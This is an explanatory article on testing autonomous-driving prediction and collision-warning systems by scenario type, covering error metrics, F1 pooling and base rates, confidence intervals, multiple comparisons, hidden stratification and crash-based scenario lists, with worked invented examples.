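# Testing autonomous-driving prediction systems scenario by scenario: merging, cut-in, braking and congestion

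## What the systems predict and how they are scored

Autonomous-driving prediction systems forecast where nearby vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians will be over the next few seconds. A self-driving car uses the forecast to plan its path, while a driver-assistance system uses it to warn the driver or apply the brakes. Researchers usually test such a system on a large set of traffic situations and publish one average score. Scenario-by-scenario testing gives separate scores for situations such as merging, vehicles cutting in and sudden braking. This matters because an average can look good even when the system fails in rare, dangerous cases. *Scenario-based Evaluation of Prediction Models for Automated Vehicles* (Muñoz Sánchez, Elfring and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that forecasts pedestrians' movements accurately on the pavement and at marked crossings but fails for the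 few who cross elsewhere.

A scenario is a short stretch of traffic, made up of a road, the road users on it and their actions over time. The international standard ISO 34501, *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems — Vocabulary* (2022), defines it as a "sequence of scenes", usually including the automated vehicle and its "interactions in the process of performing the dynamic driving task". A scene is a snapshot of everything present at one instant. In the standard's example, a pedestrian steps off the kerb, and the vehicle should slow to a stop until the pedestrian reaches the other side. The vehicle under test is called the ego vehicle. A scenario type is a class of similar scenarios, such as all cut-ins, for which testers report a separate result.

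### One cut-in, from sensor to brake

Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling on a motorway at 30 metres per second (108 km/h). A van 40 metres ahead in the next lane, travelling at 22 metres per second (79 km/h), starts to drift towards the ego vehicle's lane.

The ego vehicle's computer first turns data from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) into a list of objects, each with a position and a speed. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a component of the company's robotaxis that does this by combining the three kinds of data over time. A trajectory predictor then uses the van's recent motion, the vehicles around it and often a map to compute where the van will be at each moment of the next few seconds. Abdel Madjid, Ahmad and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, stress that the same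 past can lead to several futures, so a predictor should produce a set of possible paths with a probability for each. One path might keep the van in its lane and another might have it change lanes.

How the forecast is used depends on the product. In a self-driving car, a planner discards any path for the ego vehicle that might end in a collision and picks a safe one. At Waymo, a separate layer of software checks the chosen path before the car follows it. A forward collision warning system does less. *Hierarchical Spatio-Temporal Attention Network with Adaptive Risk-Aware Decision for Forward Collision Warning* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes one that turns the forecast into a single risk value and sounds a warning when that value exceeds a threshold. Automatic braking may follow. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 347/2012* (2012) treats warning and braking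 as successive phases, with braking beginning when the system demands a deceleration of at least 4 metres per second squared.

Predicting a cut-in gives the ego vehicle more time to respond. *Perspectives on an ALKS model in SUMO* (Alms, Couéraud and Wagner, 2024) simulated cut-ins with lanes 3.5 metres wide and cars 1.9 metres wide, which leaves 1.6 metres between the sides of two cars centred in adjacent lanes. If the van is as wide as those cars and moves sideways at 0.8 metres per second, it needs two seconds to cover that distance, during which the gap ahead shrinks from 40 metres to 24. A system that reacts only when the van enters the ego vehicle's path loses those two seconds and 16 metres. In the simulations of *Decision Making and Ride Comfort Evaluation Based on Lane-Change Prediction* (2026), predicting the lane change let the ego vehicle respond about 2.5 seconds earlier and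 avoid a collision that occurred without prediction.

Testers can evaluate the predictor alone, the warning system built on it, or the complete driving system. They score the predictor by how far its forecast paths lie from the paths vehicles actually took, the warning system by its numbers of right and wrong warnings, and the complete system by collisions, comfort and progress along the route. These results are easy to confuse, but a good or bad result at one level does not guarantee the same at the next. A forecast half a metre off may still produce the right warning, and a perfect forecast can lead to a wrong one if the warning threshold is badly chosen.

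The boundaries have also shifted as designs have changed. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the older modular design, which separates perception, prediction, planning and control, with end-to-end systems that learn the whole process from sensor data to driving. Many end-to-end systems still compute an explicit forecast as an intermediate step, and testers can score it. If a system computes no explicit forecast, testers can only test the complete system.

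### Merging, cut-in, sudden braking and congestion

Merging means that a vehicle joins a traffic stream from a slip road or an ending lane. The vehicle will almost certainly change lanes, because its own lane runs out. Its lateral intent is uncertain, meaning when it will move across and whether it will take the gap in front of the ego vehicle or the one behind. A forecast that averages the two gaps puts the vehicle in a position it would not take in either case. Merging areas also leave little margin for a mistake. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026) used traffic data to calculate how often a following car would hit the car ahead if that car braked. The rate was 19 to 23% in the partial and transition lanes around a merge and 11 to 13% in the other lanes. These rates measure calculated collision risk, not the accuracy of any predictor.

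In a cut-in, a vehicle from an adjacent lane moves into the ego vehicle's lane a short distance ahead of it. Researchers need numerical criteria to find cut-ins in recordings. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) uses eight, including a distance of at most 25 metres, a lane change lasting between 0.5 and 6 seconds and a peak sideways speed of at least 0.3 metres per second. Cut-ins are hard to predict because they can happen at short notice. A car moving sideways at 0.3 metres per second takes more than five seconds to cross the 1.6-metre gap between vehicles in adjacent lanes. At 3 metres per second, the top of the range that Alms and colleagues simulated, it takes about half a second. Many drivers who appear about to cut in also never do. *Game-Theoretic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Competitive Human Driving* (2026) starts from moments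 when a cut-in is plausible and labels each one by whether the driver completes the lane change within the next three seconds or stays in lane. A vehicle that leaves a slip road just ahead of the ego vehicle is both merging and cutting in, so testers have to decide which category to count it in.

Sudden braking means that the vehicle ahead in the same lane decelerates hard. Euro NCAP, the European body that publishes safety ratings for new cars, includes a test-track version in its *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026), in which the lead car drives at constant speed and then slows down. The lead car's direction is easy to predict, but its change of speed is not. Until it brakes, its motion may look the same as ordinary cruising. If it then brakes at 6 metres per second squared, a forecast that assumed constant speed is wrong by 3 metres after one second and by 12 metres after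 two. In a related scenario, the cut-out, the vehicle ahead leaves the lane and exposes a slower or stationary vehicle that the ego vehicle's sensors may not have detected before.

Congestion is dense, slow, stop-and-go traffic with short gaps. It is more a state of traffic than a manoeuvre, and it can include cut-ins and hard braking. Drivers speed up and slow down every few seconds, and each small slowdown briefly resembles the start of an emergency. A sensitive warning system will therefore give frequent false alarms, but making it less sensitive risks missing a real emergency.

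### Distance errors

The usual scores for a predictor are distances in metres. Let dₜ be the straight-line distance between the predicted and the actual position of a road user at time step t, and let the forecast have n steps. The average displacement error (ADE) and the final displacement error (FDE) are then:

ADE = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n

FDE = dₙ

If the forecast for a van is off by 0.5 metres after one second, 1.5 metres after two and 4 metres after three, its average displacement error (ADE) is 2 metres and its final displacement error (FDE) is 4 metres. Researchers average these figures over all road users in the test.

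For a predictor that produces k different paths, many researchers score only the best one:

minADE = the smallest of ADE₁, ADE₂, …, ADEₖ

The corresponding minFDE is the smallest final error. Suppose the predictor also produced a second path on which the van cuts in, with an ADE of 0.4 metres. The minADE is then 0.4 metres, even if the predictor rated that path very unlikely. *How vehicles change lanes after encountering crashes* (2026) avoids minADE and instead averages the error over 20 forecasts, because nobody on the road can know in advance which forecast will be best. A low minADE still means that the set included a path close to the true one, which is useful to a planner that guards against every path in the set. *Recent Advances in Multi-Agent Human Trajectory Prediction* (2025) also lists the miss rate, the share of predicted positions that fall outside a set distance from the true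 one.

Errors generally grow with the length of the forecast, so an ADE over the 1.2 seconds that Hu and colleagues forecast is not comparable with one over the 8 seconds of Waymo's public prediction challenge. These figures also don't show the direction of the error. An error of 1.6 metres along the road may be harmless, but a sideways error of the same size can wrongly place the van in or out of the ego vehicle's path.

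### Time to collision

Time to collision (TTC) is the time until two vehicles would collide if both kept their present speed and course. For one vehicle behind another, the Indian standard *AIS-185* (2026) divides the distance between them by their relative speed:

TTC = gap / (speed of the ego vehicle − speed of the vehicle ahead)

When the van enters the ego vehicle's path, the gap is 24 metres and the ego vehicle is 8 metres per second faster, so the TTC is 24 / 8 = 3 seconds.

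TTC's weak point is that it assumes constant speed. If the van brakes at 6 metres per second squared from that moment and the ego vehicle does nothing, they collide after about 1.8 seconds. If the two had been driving at the same speed, the formula would have given no finite TTC, however small the gap. *Improvement of Collision Avoidance in Cut-In Maneuvers Using Time-to-Collision Metrics* (2025) also finds that traditional TTC methods fall short when a vehicle changes lanes suddenly. How often this matters depends on the assumptions made about drivers. Across 27 combinations of reaction time and braking strength, *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* found that between 0.3% and 66.4% of the moments with a safe TTC would become collisions if the leader braked, with a median near 15%.

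TTC also does not measure how severe the collision would be. It is 2 seconds both for a gap of 4 metres closing at 2 metres per second, as in a traffic jam, and for a gap of 40 metres closing at 20 metres per second.

### Right and wrong warnings

To score a warning system, testers label each test case as dangerous or not, then check whether the system warned. The following invented results cover 1,000 cases.

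| | Danger | No danger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 90 | 30 | 120 |
| No warning | 10 | 870 | 880 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Five common measures come from this table:

- Precision is the share of warnings that were right: 90 / 120 = 0.75.
- Recall is the share of dangers that the system warned of: 90 / 100 = 0.90.
- The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two: 2 × 0.75 × 0.90 / (0.75 + 0.90) = 0.82.
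- The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that set off a warning: 30 / 900 = 3.3%.
- The false negative rate is the share of dangers that the system missed: 10 / 100 = 10%.

Recall is the share of the 100 dangers that the system caught, and the false negative rate is the share it missed. The two always add up to 1, so the recall of 0.90 here means a false negative rate of 0.10. Any results table computed on a single set of cases has to satisfy this.

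Hu and colleagues use "false alarm rate" to mean the false positive rate, which is 3.3% in the example. A driver would more naturally take it to mean the share of alarms that were false, which is 25%.

F1 rewards a balance between precision and recall, because a harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two parts. It ignores the 870 harmless cases in which the system correctly gave no warning, and it changes with the base rate, the share of test cases that are dangerous. It also treats a missed danger and a needless warning as equally bad, which few drivers would. It doesn't measure timing either, so a warning half a second before impact counts as a success unless the testers require a minimum notice. Hu and colleagues therefore also report the average warning lead time.

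### Open-loop and closed-loop testing

In open-loop testing, researchers compare a system's predictions or planned path with a recording, and the system's output does not affect what happens next. In closed-loop testing, the system drives, usually in a simulator, and the traffic responds, so an early mistake can lead to a situation that is not in the recording.

Open-loop and closed-loop scores can rank systems differently. In *Measuring What Matters*, Da, Isele and colleagues (2025) tested predictors in 9,059 real-world scenarios and found only a weak relation between a predictor's ADE and how well the car drove with it, judged by collisions, comfort and travel time. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) reports that researchers at Waymo found that open-loop error tracked closed-loop failures as they gave one family of models more data and computing power, but that this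 relation did not hold across different designs. Open-loop scores are therefore more useful for checking whether a new version of a system improves on the last than for judging which of two rival systems drives more safely.

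## What averages and per-scenario F1 scores can show

The average error on a test set depends on how well a predictor does in each scenario type and on how many cases of each type the set contains. If scenario type k makes up a share wₖ of the cases and has a mean error of Eₖ, the pooled error is:

E = w₁E₁ + w₂E₂ + … + wₙEₙ

Consider an invented test set with 95% ordinary driving and 5% cut-ins.

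| | Error in ordinary driving | Error in cut-ins | Pooled error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.4 m | 4.0 m | 0.58 m |
| Model B | 0.6 m | 1.0 m | 0.62 m |

Model A has the lower pooled error, although its error in cut-ins is four times as large as model B's. This is because its advantage of 0.2 metres in ordinary driving is weighted 19 times as heavily as its disadvantage of 3 metres in cut-ins. The ranking reverses once cut-ins make up more than 6.25% of the cases. At 10%, model B's pooled error is 0.64 metres and model A's is 0.76 metres.

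Whoever assembles the test set therefore chooses the weights, knowingly or not. *WA-JEPA* (2026), which presents a driving model, reports an overall score for 436 simulated scenarios, weighting four difficulty levels by their scenario counts (80, 157, 96 and 103). It also reports the score under two other weightings and for each of the four source datasets. Its model came first on every dataset, so reweighting the datasets alone could not have changed its rank. To estimate performance on the road, testers would need to weight each scenario type by its share of real driving.

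One good reason to want similar scores across scenario types is that the pooled error then depends less on the mix of scenarios. By the same formula, if cut-ins rise from 5% to 10% of the cases, model A's pooled error grows by 0.18 metres and model B's by only 0.02. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) gives a general bound on such changes, based on how far the shares move and how much the groups' errors differ. If all groups have the same error, a new mix does not change the pooled error. Similar scores protect only against changes in the mix, so they do not help if the cut-ins in another city are harder to predict.

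### Pooled F1

F1 scores combine differently. Write TP for the number of right warnings, FP for false alarms and FN for missed dangers. Then:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

The F1 denominator equals the number of warnings plus the number of dangers, since each correct warning counts once in both totals. Pooled F1 is therefore a mean of the per-scenario scores, weighted by each scenario type's warnings plus dangers. A scenario type with thousands of harmless cases but few warnings and few dangers hardly affects pooled F1.

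A worked example in *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) combines 10 cases with an F1 of 0.667 and 90 cases with an F1 of 0.800. The plain mean of the two scores is 0.733, but the pooled F1 is 0.796 because pooling weights them 3 to 90 rather than equally.

A method's warnings affect these weights, so two methods tested on the same cases can have different weights. One method can therefore have a higher F1 score in every scenario type but a lower F1 score overall. In these invented results, merging and cut-ins each contain 100 dangers.

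| | Right warnings | False alarms | Missed dangers | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method C, merging | 84 | 0 | 16 | 0.91 |
| Method D, merging | 90 | 10 | 10 | 0.90 |
| Method C, cut-ins | 60 | 180 | 40 | 0.35 |
| Method D, cut-ins | 20 | 0 | 80 | 0.33 |
| Method C, pooled | 144 | 180 | 56 | 0.55 |
| Method D, pooled | 110 | 10 | 90 | 0.69 |

Cut-ins, method C's worse scenario type, account for 65% of the weight in its pooled score because of its 180 false alarms. They account for 38% of the weight in method D's.

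The plain mean of the per-scenario scores avoids this reversal. Researchers often call this "macro F1", but some use the same name for the F1 of the mean precision and mean recall. In the example with 10 and 90 cases, that second formula gives 0.755 instead of 0.733. *Macro F1 and Macro F1* (2019) shows that the two formulas can rank classifiers differently, so a report has to state which one it uses.

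### The base rate

How much F1 changes with the base rate follows from a formula. With a base rate π, recall r and false positive rate f:

F1 = 2πr / (π(1 + r) + (1 − π)f)

The following figures are for a detector that always has a recall of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.05.

| Base rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| 20% | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| 5% | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| 1% | 0.15 | 0.26 |

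Suppose that half of the merging cases in a test are dangerous, but only 5% of the congestion cases are. A detector has an F1 score of 0.92 in merging and 0.63 in congestion, although it catches the same share of dangerous cases in both scenarios and gives false alarms in the same share of harmless ones. The lower score reflects a problem a driver would notice, because about half of the warnings in congestion would be false, but it isn't evidence that the detector recognises danger less well there.

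Equal scores can mislead in the same way. To reach an F1 of 0.92 in congestion with the same recall, the detector would need a false positive rate of about 0.26%, a nineteenth of its rate in merging. If base rates differ between scenario types, equal F1 scores mean that the detector's recall or false positive rate differs too.

*Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) calculates how F1 changes with the base rate when recall is 0.80 and the false positive rate is 0.10. F1 fell from 0.842 to 0.016 as the base rate fell from 50% to 0.1%. Balanced accuracy, the mean of recall and the share of harmless cases left without a warning, stayed at 0.85. *Anomaly Detection* (2021) warns against concluding that a dataset is easier because a method has a higher F1 on it.

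For this reason, Sutariya and Petersen (2025), in *meval*, advise against comparing F1 between subgroups with different base rates. They tried their statistical toolbox for medical image classifiers on pictures of skin lesions. Accuracy, which also depends on the base rate, differed significantly between patient subgroups, but they found no significant difference in AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case receives a higher risk score than a randomly chosen negative one.

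*On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) points out that the share of dangerous cases can change which of two detectors has the higher F1 score. In an invented example, a sensitive detector has a recall of 0.95 and a false positive rate of 0.10, while a cautious one has 0.80 and 0.01. The sensitive detector has the higher F1 score when half the cases are dangerous (0.93 against 0.88), but the cautious one does when 5% are (0.80 against 0.49).

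One remedy is to calculate F1 for every scenario type at the same reference base rate, using the measured recall and false positive rate in the formula above. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) calls this calibrated F1. At a reference rate of 20%, the detector in the table scores 0.86 in both merging and congestion. The false positive rate, and therefore calibrated F1, still depends on which harmless cases the testers include, because an empty road is much less likely to set off a false alarm than a near miss.

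### Measures of spread

Researchers can summarise variation between scenario types in several ways. The range is the best score minus the worst. The standard deviation uses all the scores to measure the typical distance from the mean. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean. The worst case is the lowest score. Here are three invented systems, each with F1 scores in six scenario types.

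| System | Scores | Mean | Worst | Range | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady, high | 0.93, 0.92, 0.91, 0.91, 0.90, 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.04 | 0.014 | 1.6% |
| Steady, low | 0.62, 0.61, 0.60, 0.60, 0.59, 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 0.014 | 2.4% |
| Uneven | 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.95, 0.94, 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.099 | 10.8% |

The range and standard deviation do not distinguish the two steady systems, although one is far better. The uneven system has by far the largest spread, yet even its worst score is higher than the steady, low system's best. A small spread is therefore a good sign only if the scores are also high.

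The coefficient of variation takes the mean into account, but for F1 it depends on an arbitrary choice between reporting the score and reporting the shortfall, 1 − F1. Using the shortfall gives 15.7% for the steady, high system and 3.5% for the steady, low one, which reverses their order under F1. The coefficient makes more sense for displacement errors, which are distances with a natural zero.

When F1 scores are close to 1, a small difference between them can mean a large relative difference in errors. If F1 falls from 0.99 to 0.97, errors nearly triple, from 2.0% to 5.8% of the cases that were dangerous or set off a warning.

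Equal scores can also come from opposite faults. A detector that gives no false alarms in merging but misses a third of the dangers has an F1 of 0.80. Its F1 in congestion is also 0.80 if it catches every danger there but a third of its warnings are false. The spread between the two scores is zero, although the merging result is much more dangerous. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) found a related problem in tests of seven driving agents in the CARLA simulator. The usual driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for collisions and other infractions. Even within one family of similar scenarios, that score could rank an agent that never stops above agents that stop correctly. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026) recommends keeping the underlying measurements alongside any such score.

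A developer who aims for a small spread in F1 scores across scenarios could achieve it by making a warning system worse in ordinary driving, without improving it elsewhere. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) describes a similar problem, "levelling down", in which developers equalise results between groups of people by making them worse for the better-off groups and no better for the others.

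Judging a system by its worst-case score doesn't reward lowering its better scores. The use of this measure in machine learning owes much to *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019). One task in the paper was to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs where waterbirds usually appeared against water. A conventionally trained network classified 97.3% of test images correctly on average, but only 60.0% in its worst group. When the task was to classify hair colour in photographs of celebrities, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%.

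Sagawa and colleagues then trained networks to minimise the error of the worst group instead of the average error. This helped reliably only when they also stopped the networks from fitting the training data perfectly. With that restriction, accuracy in the worst group reached 84.6% for the birds and 86.7% for hair colour, while average accuracy stayed above 93%.

The worst per-scenario error is an upper limit on the pooled error for any mix of the listed scenario types, because the pooled error is a weighted average of the per-scenario errors. Like the protection from a small spread, this limit assumes that performance within each type stays the same.

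*The Flaw of Averages* (2025) proposes another summary measure, HARMONY, which is high when an overall score represents all parts of a benchmark well. It recommends reporting HARMONY alongside accuracy. This fits the example of the three invented systems, since similar scores across scenarios mean little unless we also know how high they are.

### How much spread comes from chance

Even a detector that is equally good in every scenario type will get unequal scores, because each type contains a limited number of cases. The size of this effect follows from the counts. Call a case relevant if it was dangerous or set off a warning, and let J be the share of relevant cases in which the system gave a right warning:

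J = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

F1 = 2J / (1 + J)

If there are ν relevant cases and they are independent, J varies like the share of heads in ν tosses of a biased coin. Its standard error, the typical size of its chance variation, is √(J(1 − J)/ν). Lam, Gopal and Qian (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for the F1 Score*, multiply this by the slope of the F1 curve, 2/(1 + J)², to get:

standard error of F1 = √( F1(1 − F1)(2 − F1)² / 2ν )

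Suppose a detector's true F1 is 0.91 in each of six scenario types, as many types as Hu and colleagues used for their collision warning system, and each type has 60 relevant cases. J is then 0.835, with a standard error of 0.048. The slope of F1 with respect to J is 0.594 at that point, so the standard error of F1 is about 0.028.

The highest and lowest of six independent, normally distributed scores with the same true value are on average 2.53 standard errors apart. Chance alone would produce an average range of about 0.07, and the range would exceed 0.11 in one test in twenty. The lowest score would average about 0.87, so one scenario type would usually look weaker than the others even though none is. Halving the standard error requires four times as many relevant cases.

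A weaker system's F1 score varies more by chance, so a new method can look steadier than its comparison methods simply because it scores higher. With 55 dangers in each scenario type, the detector above might give 50 correct warnings, 5 misses and 5 false alarms. A weaker method that gives 41 correct warnings, 14 misses and 13 false alarms has an F1 of 0.75 and a standard error of 0.046. Over six types, its expected range is about 0.12, even if it too is equally good in all of them.

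### Intervals and paired comparisons

A 95% confidence interval shows how precisely a test has measured a score. The simplest method adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, but Lam and colleagues found that its intervals are too narrow in small tests and can extend above 1. They recommend intervals based on Edwin Wilson's method. For 50 right warnings and 10 errors, applying Wilson's method to J (50/60) gives an F1 between 0.84 and 0.95.

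The problem is clearest when a tiny group has a perfect score. If a system catches all 10 dangers in a scenario type, the simple method gives a recall of 1 with no uncertainty, while Wilson's interval runs from 0.72 to 1. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) also warns that the usual formula can understate the uncertainty in very small subgroups.

Another method, the bootstrap, works for almost any score. The tester randomly draws cases from the original test set, allowing repeats, to make a new set of the same size, and recalculates the score. After doing this thousands of times, the tester takes the middle 95% of the scores as the interval.

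With driving data, the tester has to resample whole scenes rather than single frames, because frames from the same scene are nearly identical and treating them as independent makes the result look too certain. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), for example, uses 6,019 frames from nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives, but they come from only 150 scenes of about 20 seconds each. Baygin and colleagues show the effect on an accuracy of 0.857, using 700 segments from 10 invented participants. The interval was 0.829 to 0.881 when they treated the segments as independent and 0.677 to 0.916 when they resampled participants.

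Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that sampling noise inflates all the common measures of differences between groups, including the range and variance. They correct the variance by subtracting the groups' average squared standard error. For example, if six per-scenario F1 scores have a standard deviation of 0.035 and each has a standard error of 0.028, the estimated true standard deviation is √(0.035² − 0.028²), or about 0.02.

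An ordinary bootstrap makes the inflation worse, because resampling adds the noise a second time. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups with identical true performance, and none of the ordinary 95% intervals for the variance contained the true value of zero. After a correction for both sources of noise, more than 99% of the intervals contained it. On real income data, the uncorrected intervals indicated clear differences in recall between racial groups and between age groups, but the corrected intervals included zero.

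Comparing two methods is easier when both run on the same cases. A hard scene tends to lower both scores, so the difference varies less than either score alone. In a paired bootstrap, the tester draws one set of scenes, scores both methods on it and records the difference. *PlanContext* (2026) compared 23 driving models this way. The top model scored 39.30 (interval 34.73 to 43.41) and the next scored 35.13 (31.19 to 38.83). These intervals overlap, but the interval for the paired difference runs from 0.74 to 7.43, so the lead is unlikely to be due to chance. From second to seventh place, the benchmark could not separate any model from the next one down.

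Testers can't pair cases when they compare one system's scores in two scenario types, because the cases are different. When each score has a standard error of 0.028, the standard error of the difference is 0.040, so a gap in F1 must reach about 0.08 to be significant at the 5% level.

These intervals also leave out variation in training, since a network retrained from a different random start may score differently. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* therefore gives the range over four versions of its risk monitor as a rough guide. For language models, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends routinely publishing standard errors and paired differences. Paired differences are just as useful for warning systems.

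### The cost of many scenario types

Dividing a test into more scenario types makes false findings more likely. If a system performs the same everywhere and testers run six independent checks at the 5% level, the probability of at least one false finding is 26%, and with 20 checks it is 64%. Comparing every pair among 20 scenario types would take 190 checks.

Sutariya and Petersen reduce the number of checks by comparing each subgroup with a complementary group. In driving, this could mean comparing cut-ins with all other scenarios. They then apply Holm's correction. With m checks, it compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. The correction makes real differences harder to detect.

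Worst-case scores also have problems. Splitting a group can lower the worst accuracy but never raise it, because the whole group's accuracy lies between those of its parts. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) notes that a few hard examples can dominate the result when there are many small groups, and suggests using the three worst groups instead of one. In *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026), the worst group varied between evaluations. When each group had its own threshold, the group that most often came last did so in only 30 to 41% of evaluations, compared with 25% if all four groups had come last equally often.

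In *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, Marchenko and Somov (2026) measured how this affects claims of improvement. They tested rewritten instructions for a language model that classifies text, and judged each by the model's accuracy in the group where it did worst. On one benchmark, the best of 36 instructions raised this accuracy by 1.9 percentage points. Chance alone would have given the best of 36 an average gain of 2.7 points.

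They also found the opposite error in a test in six languages, where the worst-group score understated an improvement. One instruction improved results in Amharic, originally the worst language, by 6.1 points, but the worst-group score rose by only 2.4 points because German had become the worst. A driving system's worst-case score could hide an improvement on cut-ins in the same way if merging became the worst scenario. Testers can avoid this by also reporting the gain in the scenario type that was worst before the change.

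Marchenko and Somov demonstrated this most clearly with random groups. On another benchmark, they found a significant gain from 17 of 22 instructions when they scored the test as a whole. When they split the same examples into ten random groups and used the worst group's score, they found no significant gain from any of the instructions. The average effect was unchanged, but the measurement was less precise. A driving test that moves from one overall score to separate scores for ten scenario types loses precision in the same way unless the testers collect more data.

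### Differences hidden inside a scenario type

A system can score well on a broad scenario type and still do poorly on some of the cases within it, because each per-scenario score is itself an average. Suppose a test contains 50 dangerous slow cut-ins and 10 dangerous fast ones, and a system catches 49 of the slow ones and 5 of the fast ones. Its recall is 0.90 for cut-ins overall but only 0.50 for the fast ones.

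An overall score can hide poor performance on a subgroup, a problem that Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) named hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. One of their examples was a network that detects a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. Its AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients who already had a chest drain and 0.77 for those who did not. A drain is the usual treatment, so the network did worst on untreated patients, whose lives were most at risk. The overall score hid this because 80% of the collapsed-lung cases in the test set had a drain.

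Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to find such groups:

- Experts can label more detailed subgroups in advance. For a network that detects hip fractures, this showed a recall of 0.900 for subtle fractures against 0.981 overall. The method misses any subgroup that the experts don't think of.
- A reviewer can look for patterns in the errors, which is how they found the problem with chest drains. Rare failures are easy to overlook.
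- An algorithm can group cases that look similar to the network. In the X-ray data, drains appeared in 84% of one low-error cluster and 17% of a high-error one. On a second dataset, the clusters did not separate the known subgroups well.

More recent work has focused on groups that no one has labelled. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) addresses medical images that lack some or all of the information needed to define subgroups. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that clustering can fail because developers train networks to ignore irrelevant variation, so a network's internal data may no longer contain the feature that explains the errors.

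A driving test has the same limitation if its records contain the type of manoeuvre but not, for example, glare or a dirty sensor. Finer labels help only if each label has enough cases. Reaching the precision calculated above takes 60 relevant cases per scenario type, or 1,200 for 20 types, and the estimate for each type still has a standard error of 0.028.

### What a per-scenario table should report

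Baygin and colleagues end their guide with a checklist for reporting machine-learning results. Adapted to scenario types and combined with the points above, a minimum would be:

- the rule that assigns cases to scenario types, including cases that fit two of them, and whether the testers fixed it before seeing the results;
- the number of separate scenes and the four counts (right warnings, false alarms, missed dangers and harmless cases without a warning) for each type;
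- the definition of danger, the warning threshold and the data used to choose it;
- an interval for each score and for each paired difference from a comparison method, calculated by resampling whole scenes;
- the worst score, the weights behind any overall score, and the spread expected from chance alone;
- the number of scenario types and methods tested, with any correction for multiple checks.

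The four counts matter most because readers can calculate all the other warning scores from them. Two invented rows illustrate the benefit, with intervals that use Wilson's method and assume one case per scene.

| | Right warnings | False alarms | Missed dangers | Harmless, no warning | Recall | False positive rate | F1 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-in | 50 | 5 | 5 | 190 | 0.91 | 2.6% | 0.91 (0.84–0.95) |
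| Congestion | 20 | 30 | 2 | 1,140 | 0.91 | 2.6% | 0.56 (0.42–0.68) |

The counts show that the system has the same recall and false positive rate in cut-ins and congestion. Its F1 score is lower in congestion only because the base rate of danger is 1.8% there, compared with 22% in cut-ins, so the F1 scores alone can make the system look as if it fails in congestion. The recall in congestion is also based on only 22 dangers.

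## How lists of dangerous scenarios are built

Testers who want a separate score for each scenario type need a list of types and a rule for assigning cases to them, and both affect the results. There are four common ways to build a list: from crash records, by systematically combining roads and manoeuvres, from recordings of everyday traffic, and from layers of description that experts define. Many projects use more than one.

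### Crash records

In *Pre-Crash Scenario Typology for Crash Avoidance Research*, Najm, Smith and Yanagisawa (2007) built a widely used US list of dangerous scenarios from a national sample of police-reported crashes. The sample represents about 5.9 million crashes in 2004, each involving at least one light vehicle such as a car, van or pickup.

They sorted the crashes by what happened just before impact, relying mainly on three entries in the crash database: the general kind of crash, what each vehicle was doing beforehand, and the event that made the crash imminent. They combined these entries into definitions and put the definitions in a fixed order. Each crash was assigned to the first definition it matched, so no crash counted twice. Causes such as losing control or running a red light came early in the order, because a system that prevents a skid is useful whatever the car would have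 hit. For example, a crash in which a car skids on ice into the car ahead counts as a loss of control, not as a crash with a lead vehicle.

The final list has 37 types, including "other". These are its lead-vehicle types and its main lane-change type. Functional years lost are the years of life lost to deaths plus the years of normal functioning lost to injuries.

| Type | Crashes | Share of crashes | Share of functional years lost |
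|---|---|---|---|
| Lead vehicle stopped | 975,000 | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| Lead vehicle decelerating | 428,000 | 7.2% | 3.6% |
| Lead vehicle at lower constant speed | 210,000 | 3.5% | 2.8% |
| Lead vehicle accelerating | 19,000 | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Changing lanes, same direction | 338,000 | 5.7% | 2.6% |

The four lead-vehicle types make up 27% of the crashes but only 15% of the years lost. Loss of control without a prior manoeuvre makes up 9% of the crashes but 17% of the years lost. The order of importance therefore depends on whether the list's users rank the types by frequency or by harm.

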